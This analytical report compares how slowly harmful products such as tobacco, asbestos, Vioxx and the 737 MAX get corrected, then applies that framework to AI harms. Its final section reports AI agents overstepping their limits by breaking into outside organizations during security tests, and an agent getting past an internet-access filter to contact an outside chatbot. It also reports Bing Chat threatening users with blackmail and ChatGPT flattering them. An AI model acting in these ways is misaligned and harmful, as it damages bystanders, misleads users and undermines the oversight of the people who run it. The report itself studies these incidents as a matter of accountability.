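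As Manville and other large manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers began suing companies with a weaker connection to asbestos. In 2005 Stephen Carroll and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims against more than 8,000 companies by the end of 2002. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion. Only 42 cents of each dollar reached the claimants, and the rest went to lawyers and other legal costs.

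Some of the people who paid had no connection with asbestos. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, much of it on American asbestos and pollution claims under policies written decades earlier. Its capital came from wealthy individuals, known as Names, who had accepted unlimited liability. Many of the Names who were ruined had joined long after the insurers collected the premiums.

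### Cigarette companies

In November 1998 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. Four other states had already settled for about $40 billion. The companies also agreed to stop advertising on billboards and to close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group.

On the day the states signed, the two biggest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. Americans were smoking about 23.5 billion packs a year, so the same increase across the industry would bring in about $10.6 billion a year, or $9.5 billion if sales fell by a tenth. Payments to all fifty states averaged about $9.8 billion a year, so the price increase alone covered nearly the whole amount.

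Competition did not prevent this because each company paid according to how many cigarettes it sold, which raised every large company's costs by about the same amount per pack. States also passed laws requiring small manufacturers that had not signed to set money aside, which made it harder for them to undercut the others. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, writing about an earlier version of the deal, pointed out that such payments are essentially a tax on cigarettes. The cost fell mostly on addicted smokers, including many people the companies had deceived. The higher price did reduce smoking, which was probably worth more to public health than the money.

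The settlement compensated states for medical bills but paid nothing directly to smokers, and the federal fraud case didn't compensate them either. The government had asked the court to make the companies give up $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the law allowed only measures to prevent future fraud. Starting in late 2017, the companies had to publish statements admitting the dangers of smoking.

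Canadian smokers did better. In 2015 a Quebec court ordered three companies to pay about C$15 billion to smokers and former smokers. The companies lost most of their appeal in 2019, and all three sought creditor protection. In March 2025 an Ontario judge approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion. Most of it goes to provincial governments, but more than C$6 billion is for people with smoking-related diseases. The companies will pay a large part of the settlement out of future profits over many years, so those payments depend on Canadians continuing to smoke.

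### Makers of lead additives

GM and Standard Oil sold the Ethyl Corporation for about $200 million in 1962, before there was any penalty to pay and three years before Clair Patterson published his challenge to the industry's research. Ethyl's new owners had time to move into other chemicals as American sales of the lead additive shrank, and they kept selling it abroad.

Innospec pleaded guilty to bribery in 2010 and paid about $40 million to American and British authorities, who had reduced their demands because the company could not afford more. None of the payment was for harm from its lead. By contrast, three makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to clean up homes in ten Californian cities and counties, after a court found that their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The paint was still on the walls to be cleaned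 up, whereas gasoline exhaust had long since dispersed.

### The penalty for each death or injury

Boeing's $18.6 billion in costs from the MAX comes to about $54 million for each of the 346 people killed. Merck's $6.6 billion in settlements comes to about $100,000 for each of an estimated 64,000 extra illnesses, based on the trial that ended sales. The cigarette companies' $246 billion comes to about $20,000 for each of the 12 million Americans whom smoking killed in 25 years, before subtracting what the companies recovered through prices. The makers of leaded gasoline paid close to nothing for each person harmed.

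American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million. By that measure, Boeing paid several times the value of the lives lost, while the cigarette companies paid about a fifth of one percent. The comparison is crude, because most of Boeing's money went to airlines and idle factories, and some smokers would have accepted the risk if they had understood it. But adjusting for these differences would not come close to closing the gap. Boeing paid so much because regulators grounded its best-selling aircraft, while cigarettes stayed on sale.

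### Fines and lost trust

A firm's market value can fall by more than its expected legal bills because customers and investors no longer trust it. Economists call this extra loss the reputational penalty, and usually estimate it by subtracting the costs they can identify from the total fall in value.

Merck's case shows how uncertain the subtraction can be. Rotthoff notes that Vioxx had about nine years of patent protection left. If half of its $2.5 billion in yearly sales was profit, those years were worth about $7.8 billion in 2004 at a discount rate of 8 percent. The settlements and lawyers' fees were worth about $6 billion more. That leaves $13 billion of the $26.8 billion fall in Merck's market value, which may reflect lost trust in its other drugs or fear of larger damages than it eventually paid. Merck's shares were worth more than $50 when it settled in 2007, compared with about $45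 before the withdrawal, which suggests that much of the $13 billion reflected fear of larger damages.

Errors of this kind partly cancel out across many firms. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied 478 cases between 1980 and 2000 in which companies had allegedly broken environmental rules. Their event study covered the two days around the first press report of each case. The asset manager Mirova reports, in a summary of the same title, that first allegations reduced share value by 1.69 percent on average, and formal charges by 1.58 percent.

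Fines and clean-up costs averaged 2.26 percent of a company's market value in the 148 cases with penalty data, but its shares had lost only 0.62 percent, so none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. The shares may have fallen too little because some investors already expected the bad news, especially when the first report was of a settlement. When those settlement cases were excluded, about a fifth of the loss remained after subtracting fines and clean-up costs, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The loss was larger when the eventual fine was larger, but it did not depend on the type of harm.

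*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, a 1999 working paper by Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, gives the likely reason. An electroplating company that dumps poison into a storm sewer hurts fishermen downstream who, like the pedestrians hit by the pizza parlour's van, were never its customers.

The working paper also shows that fines are erratic. The average fine or damage award was $9.43 million, but the median was only $600,000, and neither the company's size nor the nature of the violation explained much of the variation. If fines are the main penalty for harming strangers, a company may have little idea what its pollution will cost.

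Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 analysis and got the same result. In more recent cases, they found that reputational penalties were still insignificant on average and that share prices fell less. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value, so the main deterrent had weakened. Wehrly worked on both studies, but the second does more than check the first because it uses new data.

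Companies that deceive the people they do business with fare much worse. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost 38 percent of their market value. About two thirds of that loss came from damage to their reputations, which cost them more than seven times as much as the legal penalties. Most of the rest came from removing the false profits from the share price. A VoxEU column on fines by British financial regulators reports that companies' market value fell by nine times the fine on average, but only when the misconduct hurt customers or investors.

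These studies treat whatever remains after subtracting the known costs as reputation, so it can include fears of lawsuits or of problems that investors have not yet heard of. A company that falsifies its accounts also gives investors a reason to doubt every other number it has published. Even so, the difference between harming customers and harming strangers is large and appears in several datasets.

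### Recalls and air crashes

Product recalls fit the same pattern, though the evidence is less consistent. In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that when drug and car companies recalled products, their shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recall. Competitors' shares also fell, perhaps because buyers worried about the whole type of product. In 1988 George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of significant losses. Car recalls are frequent and many are minor, so investors may have little reason to react to a typical one. Drug recalls are rarer and often end sales of the product.

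When an aircraft crashes, investors tend to blame the airline. *Mathematical Modeling of the Financial Impact of Air Crashes on Airlines* (Alcaide, Celani and colleagues, 2022) examined eight accidents between 2001 and 2015. After fatal crashes, the airlines' shares fell at once, whatever the cause, but the manufacturers' shares did not fall abnormally. The sample is small, and the paper cites research showing that the cause can matter. In 1987 Andrew Chalk found that when a crash was linked to the manufacturer, the manufacturer's shares lost about 1 percent on the first day and nearly 5 percent over eight days. Other researchers found significant losses when the news media blamed the manufacturer.

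Boeing's shares fell 6.6 percent on the day of the Lion Air crash, when fears of a trade war were also pushing the market down, but the fall did not last.

Investors may have become quicker to blame Boeing since then. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) examines eight incidents in the first half of 2024, none of them fatal. Boeing's shares fell around these dates, while those of its competitors Airbus and Embraer rose. Airlines as a group were unaffected, but those with many Boeing aircraft lost value. This is the kind of market discipline that Polinsky and Shavell expect, though it came five years after the grounding. The incidents were so close together that their individual effects are hard to separate.

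### Did the news come in time?

Investors seem to have responded sensibly to most of the news they received, and their errors went in both directions, as one would expect of reasonable guesses. Rotthoff argues that the market reacted to the Vioxx withdrawal completely and immediately. With hindsight, it probably overestimated Merck's legal costs. It underestimated the cost of Boeing's grounding, which at first looked likely to last weeks or months. Boeing's shares were about 11 percent below their pre-crash price after two days and about 23 percent below it at the end of 2019.

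But the prospect of a falling share price can deter a company only if its managers expect the bad news to come out soon enough to matter to them. Suppose that at the end of 2000 Merck had been choosing whether to withdraw Vioxx or keep selling it until 2004. On the earlier assumption that half of sales was profit, the profit from the extra years was worth about $4.1 billion at the end of 2000. Discounted to the same date, the three later settlements cost about $3.5 billion, or a little over $4 billion with lawyers' fees.

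Even if Merck had known exactly what would happen, it would have roughly broken even after legal bills by continuing to sell. It did not know, and if it had thought there was only an even chance of anyone proving the danger, continuing to sell would have looked clearly profitable. The calculation leaves out damage to Merck's reputation, which would count against waiting, but it also attributes to the delay some injuries that happened before 2001, which makes waiting look worse than it was. It shows that the penalty gave Merck's managers little financial reason to look harder for the truth, though not how they actually reasoned, since there is good evidence that they believed the drug was safe.

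News of the harm from asbestos and tobacco came after the managers who made the important decisions had retired or died. At Boeing it came within three years of the redesign, but by then 346 people had died.

Goldberg and Zipursky argue that lawsuits can make a harm public sooner by revealing "what top managers knew about the problem, when they knew it", in the words of the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017). But a defendant can avoid much of this disclosure by paying. Because Boeing had accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, the Chicago juries decided only how much it owed. Nadia Milleron, Samya Stumo's mother, told Democracy Now! that her family's trial "was not about accountability", and that she still wanted to expose what had happened inside the company.

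## Which feature delays correction most, and whether the five cases are typical

Boeing faced its main penalty about three years after strong evidence emerged against the 737 MAX, while the cigarette companies faced theirs after 47 years. Four features could explain such differences: concealment, diffuse causation (harm that nobody can confidently trace to the product), latency (the delay between exposure and injury), and harm to people who did not buy the product. The five products have overlapping combinations of these features, so it is hard to tell from them alone which matters most. Three other products that each lack some of these features make the comparison easier.

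### Thalidomide, DES and CT scanners

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. A few tablets early in pregnancy could leave a child with severely shortened arms or legs. Hamburg recorded one such case among 212,000 births between 1930 and 1955, but 8 among 6,420 births in the year or so to October 1961, a rate about 260 times as high. Nobody made the connection for four years, partly because each hospital saw only a case or two. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal what he suspected. The company withdrew the drug within two weeks, after a newspaper reported his warning. About 10,000 children worldwide had been injured.

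Grünenthal had been much less forthcoming about another danger, nerve damage, which doctors had been reporting in patients since 1959. For about two years the company played their reports down. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the Merrell company for more evidence about the nerve damage, and thalidomide never went on sale there.

DES is a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed from the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. A trial in 1953 showed that it did not work, but some doctors went on prescribing it. In April 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors almost never saw at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the disease. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of all seven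 exposed women falling among the eight patients would be

C(8,7) / C(40,7) = 8 / 18,643,560,

or about one in 2.3 million. In November the FDA told doctors to stop giving the drug to pregnant women. The cancer affects only about one in 1,000 exposed daughters, so DES could have gone unsuspected for much longer if the disease had been a common one.

In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. It had reconfigured its CT scanner a year earlier and found the mistake after a patient reported losing hair. According to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, the FDA and the courts cleared the scanners' makers because the hospitals had set the machines up wrongly. But extensive news coverage had made doctors and patients worry about radiation. Patent applications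 for radiation safety more than doubled between 2005–09 and 2010–15, relative to those for other features of such equipment. The makers also revived a long-shelved imaging method that could cut doses by up to 80 or 90 percent.

Ordinary scans carry a risk that is much harder to see. Researchers estimated in 2009 that the CT scans Americans had in 2007 alone would eventually cause about 29,000 cancers. These will appear over decades, and nobody will be able to distinguish them from cancers with other causes. Before 2009 doctors had mostly wanted faster scanners and sharper images, and sharper images required more radiation. A visible injury led people to demand protection from the hidden cancer risk.

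### The eight products compared

| Product | Concealment | Diffuse causation | Latency | Harm to non-buyers | Years of exposure before strong evidence | Years from evidence to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Yes | Partly | 20–50 years | Some | About 65 | 47 |
| Asbestos | Yes | Partly | 10–50 years | Mostly | About 50 | 43 |
| Leaded gasoline | Yes | Yes | Years | Mostly | 1 or 56 | 51 or none |
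| Vioxx | Disputed | Yes | Months | No | 1 | 4 |
| 737 MAX | Yes | No | Minutes | Mostly | None | 3 |
| Thalidomide | Of nerve damage | No | Months | Yes, children | 4 | Under 1 |
| DES | Little sign of it | No | 15–22 years | Yes, daughters | 24 | Under 1 |
| CT overdoses | No | No | Weeks | Yes, patients | About 1 | About 1 |

Many of these entries are judgement calls. For thalidomide and DES, the penalty is lost sales, because compensation took much longer. The makers of CT scanners were not penalized, so the last figure is roughly how long it took them to respond to their customers' new concern. Leaded gasoline has two sets of figures, one for workers and one for children.

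Latency mainly postpones the evidence. DES was in use for 24 years before the first cancers were linked to it, and the FDA acted less than a year later. Once there is evidence, diffuse causation seems to delay correction more. Vioxx injured people within months or a few years, but because heart attacks are common, Merck could plausibly explain them another way and kept selling the drug for four years. All the delays of more than forty years involved products with both features.

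Asbestos fits this pattern less well, because mesothelioma has hardly any other cause. But doctors did not connect the disease to asbestos until 1960, thirty years after the evidence that asbestos scars the lungs, and Clarence Borel's lawsuit did not succeed until 1973.

Harm to people who did not buy the product does not distinguish the slow cases from the quick ones. The DES daughters and most of the dead on the two 737 MAX flights had not chosen the product, and in both cases regulators acted soon after the harm became clear. But the buyers had reason to care about these victims, since mothers care about their daughters and airlines lose money when their passengers die. Leaded gasoline comes closest to harming only strangers, and only regulation ended its sale.

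### How much time concealment buys

Of the five cases, the 737 MAX comes closest to showing how long concealment can delay correction without latency or diffuse causation. Boeing's silence about MCAS kept the aircraft flying for 22 months. Grünenthal's reassurances about nerve damage lasted about two years. Cigarette companies denied the link to cancer for more than four decades.

In a simple model, concealment multiplies the time it would take to discover a danger anyway, so the same effort at concealment adds more delay when the harm is hard to discover. If outsiders have a chance h of discovering a danger in any year, the average wait is 1/h years. If the maker blocks half of these discoveries, the average wait doubles. When h is 50 percent, concealment adds two years, from two to four. When h is 4 percent, because the harm is slow and hard to trace, it adds 25 years, from 25 to 50.

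If anything, the model understates the difference, because it assumes a maker can block half the discoveries in both cases. A maker can deny only what outsiders cannot easily check. Boeing had to describe MCAS to its customers within two weeks of the Lion Air crash, because the flight recorder had shown that something was pushing the nose down. Smokers, by contrast, could not check the tobacco companies' claim that the science was unsettled. Concealment is therefore more effective and more tempting when the harm is diffuse and slow, which may be why it appears so often alongside those features.

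### What eight cases can show

Eight products are very few for judging four features. If the features had nothing to do with delay, there would be a 1 in 56 chance, or about 2 percent, that the three products with delays of more than forty years would be the three that are both diffuse and slow. But any of the four features, or any of their six pairs, could have matched the long delays, so the chance of at least one match could be as high as 18 percent. The calculation also treats the eight products as a random sample, although thalidomide and DES are famous partly because their distinctive injuries exposed them. It also uses the earlier date for leaded gasoline. With the later date, the pattern rests on cigarettes and asbestos.

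Other explanations fit nearly as well, and one is timing. Evidence against cigarettes, asbestos and leaded gasoline first appeared before 1951, when regulators were weaker and injured people rarely won in court. Vioxx, the 737 MAX and the CT overdoses came half a century later. Thalidomide and DES count against this explanation, since they lost their markets in 1961 and 1971, while cigarettes and asbestos were still selling well. But dozens of companies made DES, it had no patent, and doctors already had reason to think it useless in pregnancy, so no company had much to lose by giving up those sales, whereas tobacco companies had almost everything to lose.

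The five main products also appear here because they proved harmful, which is reasonable when asking what delays the correction of a harmful product. But famous cases may have longer delays than obscure ones, because products that makers fixed quickly and quietly do not get books written about them. Harms that nobody has discovered yet are missing too, and they would lengthen the average delay. Adding another notorious case would not correct these gaps. PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, seems to fit the pattern well, but it is well known for the same reasons as asbestos. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, DuPont's toxicologists noticed around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, the company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

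These cases also cannot show how often a suspected product turns out to be safe. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a product on early evidence needs to know that rate.

### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of hazards, in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. In every case in the first volume, officials had ignored early warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, acting on a false alarm, but no suitable ones emerged. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* searches for such examples systematically, building on an article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007).

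They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk was not real. To judge the evidence, they relied first on international expert panels, then on national ones, and then on journal articles.

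About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain and Agent Orange. For another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest did not meet the definition for other reasons, such as no regulator having acted. Only four were genuine false alarms: the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Of these, only saccharin and irradiated food were products under suspicion.

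Four out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate, because a few authors critical of regulation supplied most of the list. Among the cases that the evidence had settled, about 30 were real risks and 4 were false alarms, so roughly 12 percent were false. That is still reassuring for regulators, but the figure depends heavily on how one sorts the cases.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, replied in the journal that had published the 2007 article. He argued that the article's criteria for a "real" risk were so loose that they could admit risks that did not exist, for instance by treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The Perrier case partly supports his objection. In 1990 the company recalled its bottled water because it contained traces of benzene, which causes cancer. Its share of the British market fell from 32 to 17 percent within a month, according to figures that Polinsky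 and Shavell cite. The FDA estimated that drinking about a pint a day for life would raise a person's risk of cancer by one in a million, but Hansen and Tickner list this as a real risk. They concede that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

The definition also leaves out every alarm that regulators did not act on. One was the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. If buyers and courts are supposed to punish dangerous products, their mistakes matter as much as those of regulators.

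### Products punished by mistake

In November 1986 *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Audi cars that drivers said had suddenly accelerated out of control. Audi's American sales fell 69 percent, from 74,000 in 1985 to 22,943 in 1988. In 1989 a government study concluded that most of these drivers had probably pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. The layout of the pedals may have contributed, but the car did not have the defect that buyers feared. Sudden accidents and television coverage of the brand help buyers punish a dangerous product quickly, but they don't help buyers judge whether the product was at fault.

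Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, shows that diffuse causation can also make a safe product look dangerous. Merrell, which also tried to bring thalidomide to the United States, sold it from 1956 to 1983, and women used it in some 33 million pregnancies. About 3 percent of all babies have a serious birth defect, so roughly a million of these women's children would have had one even if the drug was harmless. Each family could see only that the mother had taken the drug and the child had a defect.

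Merrell won nearly all the lawsuits but withdrew Bendectin in 1983, when insurance reportedly cost about half of what the drug earned. Many studies found no link between the drug and birth defects. After the withdrawal, the rate of birth defects did not fall, and more pregnant women went to hospital with severe nausea. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Hansen and Tickner exclude Bendectin from their false alarms because no regulator had banned it.

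Silicone breast implants are a less clear-cut case. Many women with implants developed joint pain and diseases of the immune system, and sued. The FDA restricted the implants in 1992, and Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995. In 1999 an expert panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, found no convincing evidence that implants caused these diseases, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2006. But the panel also found that implants often ruptured or hardened, leading to more surgery, and since 2011 the FDA has linked some textured implants to a rare lymphoma. Hansen and Tickner are right that "the jury is still out" on implants in general, but they are probably too cautious about the diseases behind the lawsuits that bankrupted Dow Corning.

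The lawsuits also affected companies that had not made the implants. Recipients of failed jaw implants filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had only supplied a material to the bankrupt manufacturer. DuPont then stopped supplying materials for any permanent implant, and several other large suppliers left the market. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, whose work Brookings describes, estimated that patenting of medical implants fell to about 35 percent below what it would otherwise have been, including for devices such as pacemakers and heart valves. Many of the lost inventions were probably not dangerous, though some may have been.

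### Why a maker may prefer not to know

Only studies of many people can show whether a drug like Bendectin or Vioxx is harmful, and *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that American law gives manufacturers a reason not to do them. An injured person must produce scientific evidence that the product can cause her illness, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to create that evidence. If it does no research, she generally has no case. If it finds a danger, it gives her lawyer evidence and its regulator a reason to demand more tests. If it finds nothing, it gains little, because buyers tend to assume that products are safe anyway and competitors can use the results for free.

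Suppose that testing a chemical for slow effects costs $3 million, about what a cancer test on animals cost in the mid-1990s. There is a 10 percent chance that the chemical will do $500 million of harm. If the test reveals this, the company will withdraw the product and lose $100 million of profit. Testing therefore costs it

$3 million + 0.1 × $100 million = $13 million

on average. If it does not test, it pays for the harm only if somebody else proves it, with probability u, and its expected cost is

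0.1 × u × $500 million = u × $50 million.

The company will test only if u is above 26 percent. For a harm that is slow and hard to trace, u might be 5 percent, so not testing would cost the company $2.5 million, compared with $13 million for testing. The public would be better off with the test, which prevents $50 million of expected harm. The features that let a maker hide what it knows therefore also discourage it from finding out. Wagner notes that her argument may not hold for immediate injuries or signature diseases, where u is close to one.

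After *Borel*, makers could not escape liability by avoiding research, but that rule helps an injured person only once she can prove that the product made her ill. Paying victims in proportion to the probability that the product harmed them might even make this problem worse because, as Wagner points out, a company with no studies might be the only one sure of paying nothing.

Companies may also avoid writing down what they have considered. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes a jury that ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages over a minivan's door latch. Chrysler had calculated that a different latch would cost $100,000 in new tools and 50 cents a vehicle, and had decided it was not worthwhile. The plaintiffs' lawyers presented this analysis as proof of cold-bloodedness. An appeals court later overturned the award. In an experiment, mock jurors punished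 a company for weighing costs against lives even though it followed the government's own method. Viscusi thinks product liability often does more harm than good, whereas Wagner wants courts to hold manufacturers responsible for basic testing, but both conclude that the law can punish a company for studying its own risks.

How often companies choose ignorance is harder to establish. Wagner relies on a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, which found no toxicity information for 78 percent of the chemicals that American industry produced at a rate of at least a million pounds a year. The figure was 38 percent for pesticides and 25 percent for drugs, which makers generally have to test before sale. This shows that legal requirements lead to more testing, but not that fear of lawsuits discourages testing, because a company might skip a test to save money.

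Makers of the most notorious products often controlled research instead of avoiding it, as the lead industry did by paying for Robert Kehoe's laboratory. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that many companies have postponed liability in this way, since plaintiffs need the same research to prove their cases. Merck paid for the trials that exposed the harm of Vioxx, but it ran them to find benefits that could have increased sales.

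## Which AI harms are hidden, hard to trace or slow to appear

A single AI system can do several kinds of harm, and buyers will notice some much sooner than others. A lawyer who cites a legal precedent invented by a chatbot will probably learn of the error from the judge. But if software that helps doctors also makes them worse at working without it, the doctors and their patients may never find out. So it makes sense to apply the four features from the earlier cases to each kind of harm separately.

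The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, reviews the science on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. It says that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Polinsky and Shavell make much the same point about products in general.

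The table compares five kinds of harm. Several entries are judgement calls, especially those in the last row, which describes a danger that researchers know mainly from experiments.

| Kind of harm | Concealment | Diffuse causation | Latency | Harm to non-buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain errors | Difficult: users posted Bing Chat's threats online | No: the user has the text | Seconds to days | Some: clients and patients of people who rely on the answer |
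| Break-ins by AI agents | Possible for a while: Anthropic's came out after about three months | Partly: computer logs record the attack, but not always whose agent it was | Minutes | Yes: the victims were outside organizations |
| Mental illness in chatbot users | Possible: the companies hold the conversations | Yes: these illnesses are common without chatbots | Unknown: there are few long-term studies | Little: mainly the users themselves |
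| Loss of human skill | Little sign of it: researchers published the main evidence | Yes: a difference of about two patients per doctor in three months | Months for the skill, often ten years or more for a resulting cancer | Yes: patients |
| Aims that tests do not reveal | The developer may not know | Unclear: it depends on what the model does | Unknown: until the model meets a situation that the tests left out | Probably |

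### Errors that users can see

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. Users soon found that it was sometimes hostile, and one reported a message that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and it started praising almost anything users wrote. Users mocked it on social media, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company later acknowledged that its tests had looked good, although some testers had felt that something was slightly off.

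Failures like these surface quickly because so many people use the product. Suppose a model does something alarming once in every million conversations. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the public has 10 million conversations a day, about ten people will see it on the first day, and each can post a copy. Vioxx also had millions of users, but none of them could tell that the drug had caused a heart attack. An AI developer can also change a model for all its users at once, whereas Boeing needed well over a year to get the 737 MAX flying again.

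Users are a much poorer check on errors they cannot recognize or do not mind. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained chatbots to sound warmer. The warmer versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests. Users notice the warmth immediately, but many cannot judge the medical advice, just as smokers could judge a cigarette only by its taste. Users complained about extreme flattery in 2025, but milder flattery might have pleased them.

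### Break-ins by AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, for example by running code or logging in to websites. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

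The break-ins by Anthropic's models took longer to come out. On July 30 the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests that it had set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public may have learned of the earliest break-in at least three months after it happened. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had reported the incident by September 25.

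Each of these delays includes the time before the developer noticed and the time it then took to tell the public. Only the second part can be concealment, and some of it may be reasonable, because a company should warn the victims and fix the security flaw before it publishes the details. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week to notice. The dates for Anthropic's tests do not show how much of the three months passed before Anthropic noticed, and that matters more for judging the company than the total delay.

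All of these delays were much shorter than Boeing's 22 months of silence about MCAS, partly because a break-in leaves records. A victim with good logs can see what an intruder did, as crash investigators could with the flight recorders. But those logs may not show who sent the intruder, and organizations with poor logs may never notice a break-in. The typical delay could also be longer, since these are only the cases that have become public.

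The victims were bystanders, like the people who breathed lead from other drivers' cars. But a hacked organization can identify its loss, has lawyers and can complain publicly, while a child who had lost four IQ points could do none of this. A court would still have to decide who was responsible, which is fairly easy in the 2026 cases because the developers were running the tests themselves. Bengio and colleagues expect responsibility to be harder to assign when one company trains a model, another builds an application with it and a customer gives it instructions.

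### Mental illness among chatbot users

Some harms to chatbot users look more like the harm from Vioxx. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 490,000 people. Some families have sued after suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. But Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness. People who are already vulnerable may use chatbots more, and some research suggests that chatbots could then reinforce their delusions.

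If about 25 in 100,000 people develop psychosis in any year, then 175,000 of 700 million chatbot users would develop it even if chatbots were harmless. If chatbots raised that risk by a tenth, they would cause 17,500 extra cases a year. A psychiatrist could not detect that increase among her own patients, and a trial would need to follow about 6.6 million people in each group for a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

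Researchers do not always need trials of that size. They could compare people's chatbot use with their medical records, as others did with Vioxx and heart attacks. But they would have to link conversations held by AI companies to diagnoses held by health services, and Bengio and colleagues list researchers' limited access to real conversations as one of the main gaps in the evidence. The effect might also be small, or even beneficial on balance. Specialized chatbots have produced small to moderate improvements in people with depression, and studies disagree about whether AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional conversation, make users more or less lonely.

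### Doctors with the software switched off

The best evidence that AI can weaken human skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to examine the bowel and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a pooled analysis of 20 trials, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI software in late 2021 for a trial that turned it on or off depending on the date. They compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations done without it in the three months afterwards. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change, so that doctors could get used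 to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. After it arrived, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without it, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Bengio and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a fall of 6 percent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

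The doctors could hardly have noticed the decline. The 648 later examinations averaged about 34 per doctor. A doctor would have found adenomas in about 10 of those 34 patients at the old rate and about 8 at the new one, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. A patient with a missed adenoma would feel nothing. Many adenomas never become cancer, and those that do usually take ten years or more.

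The software may not have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, counting those done with and without it. Busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The real increase was probably larger, because 1,382 leaves out the first 100 examinations at each clinic. Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have behaved differently when the software was off.

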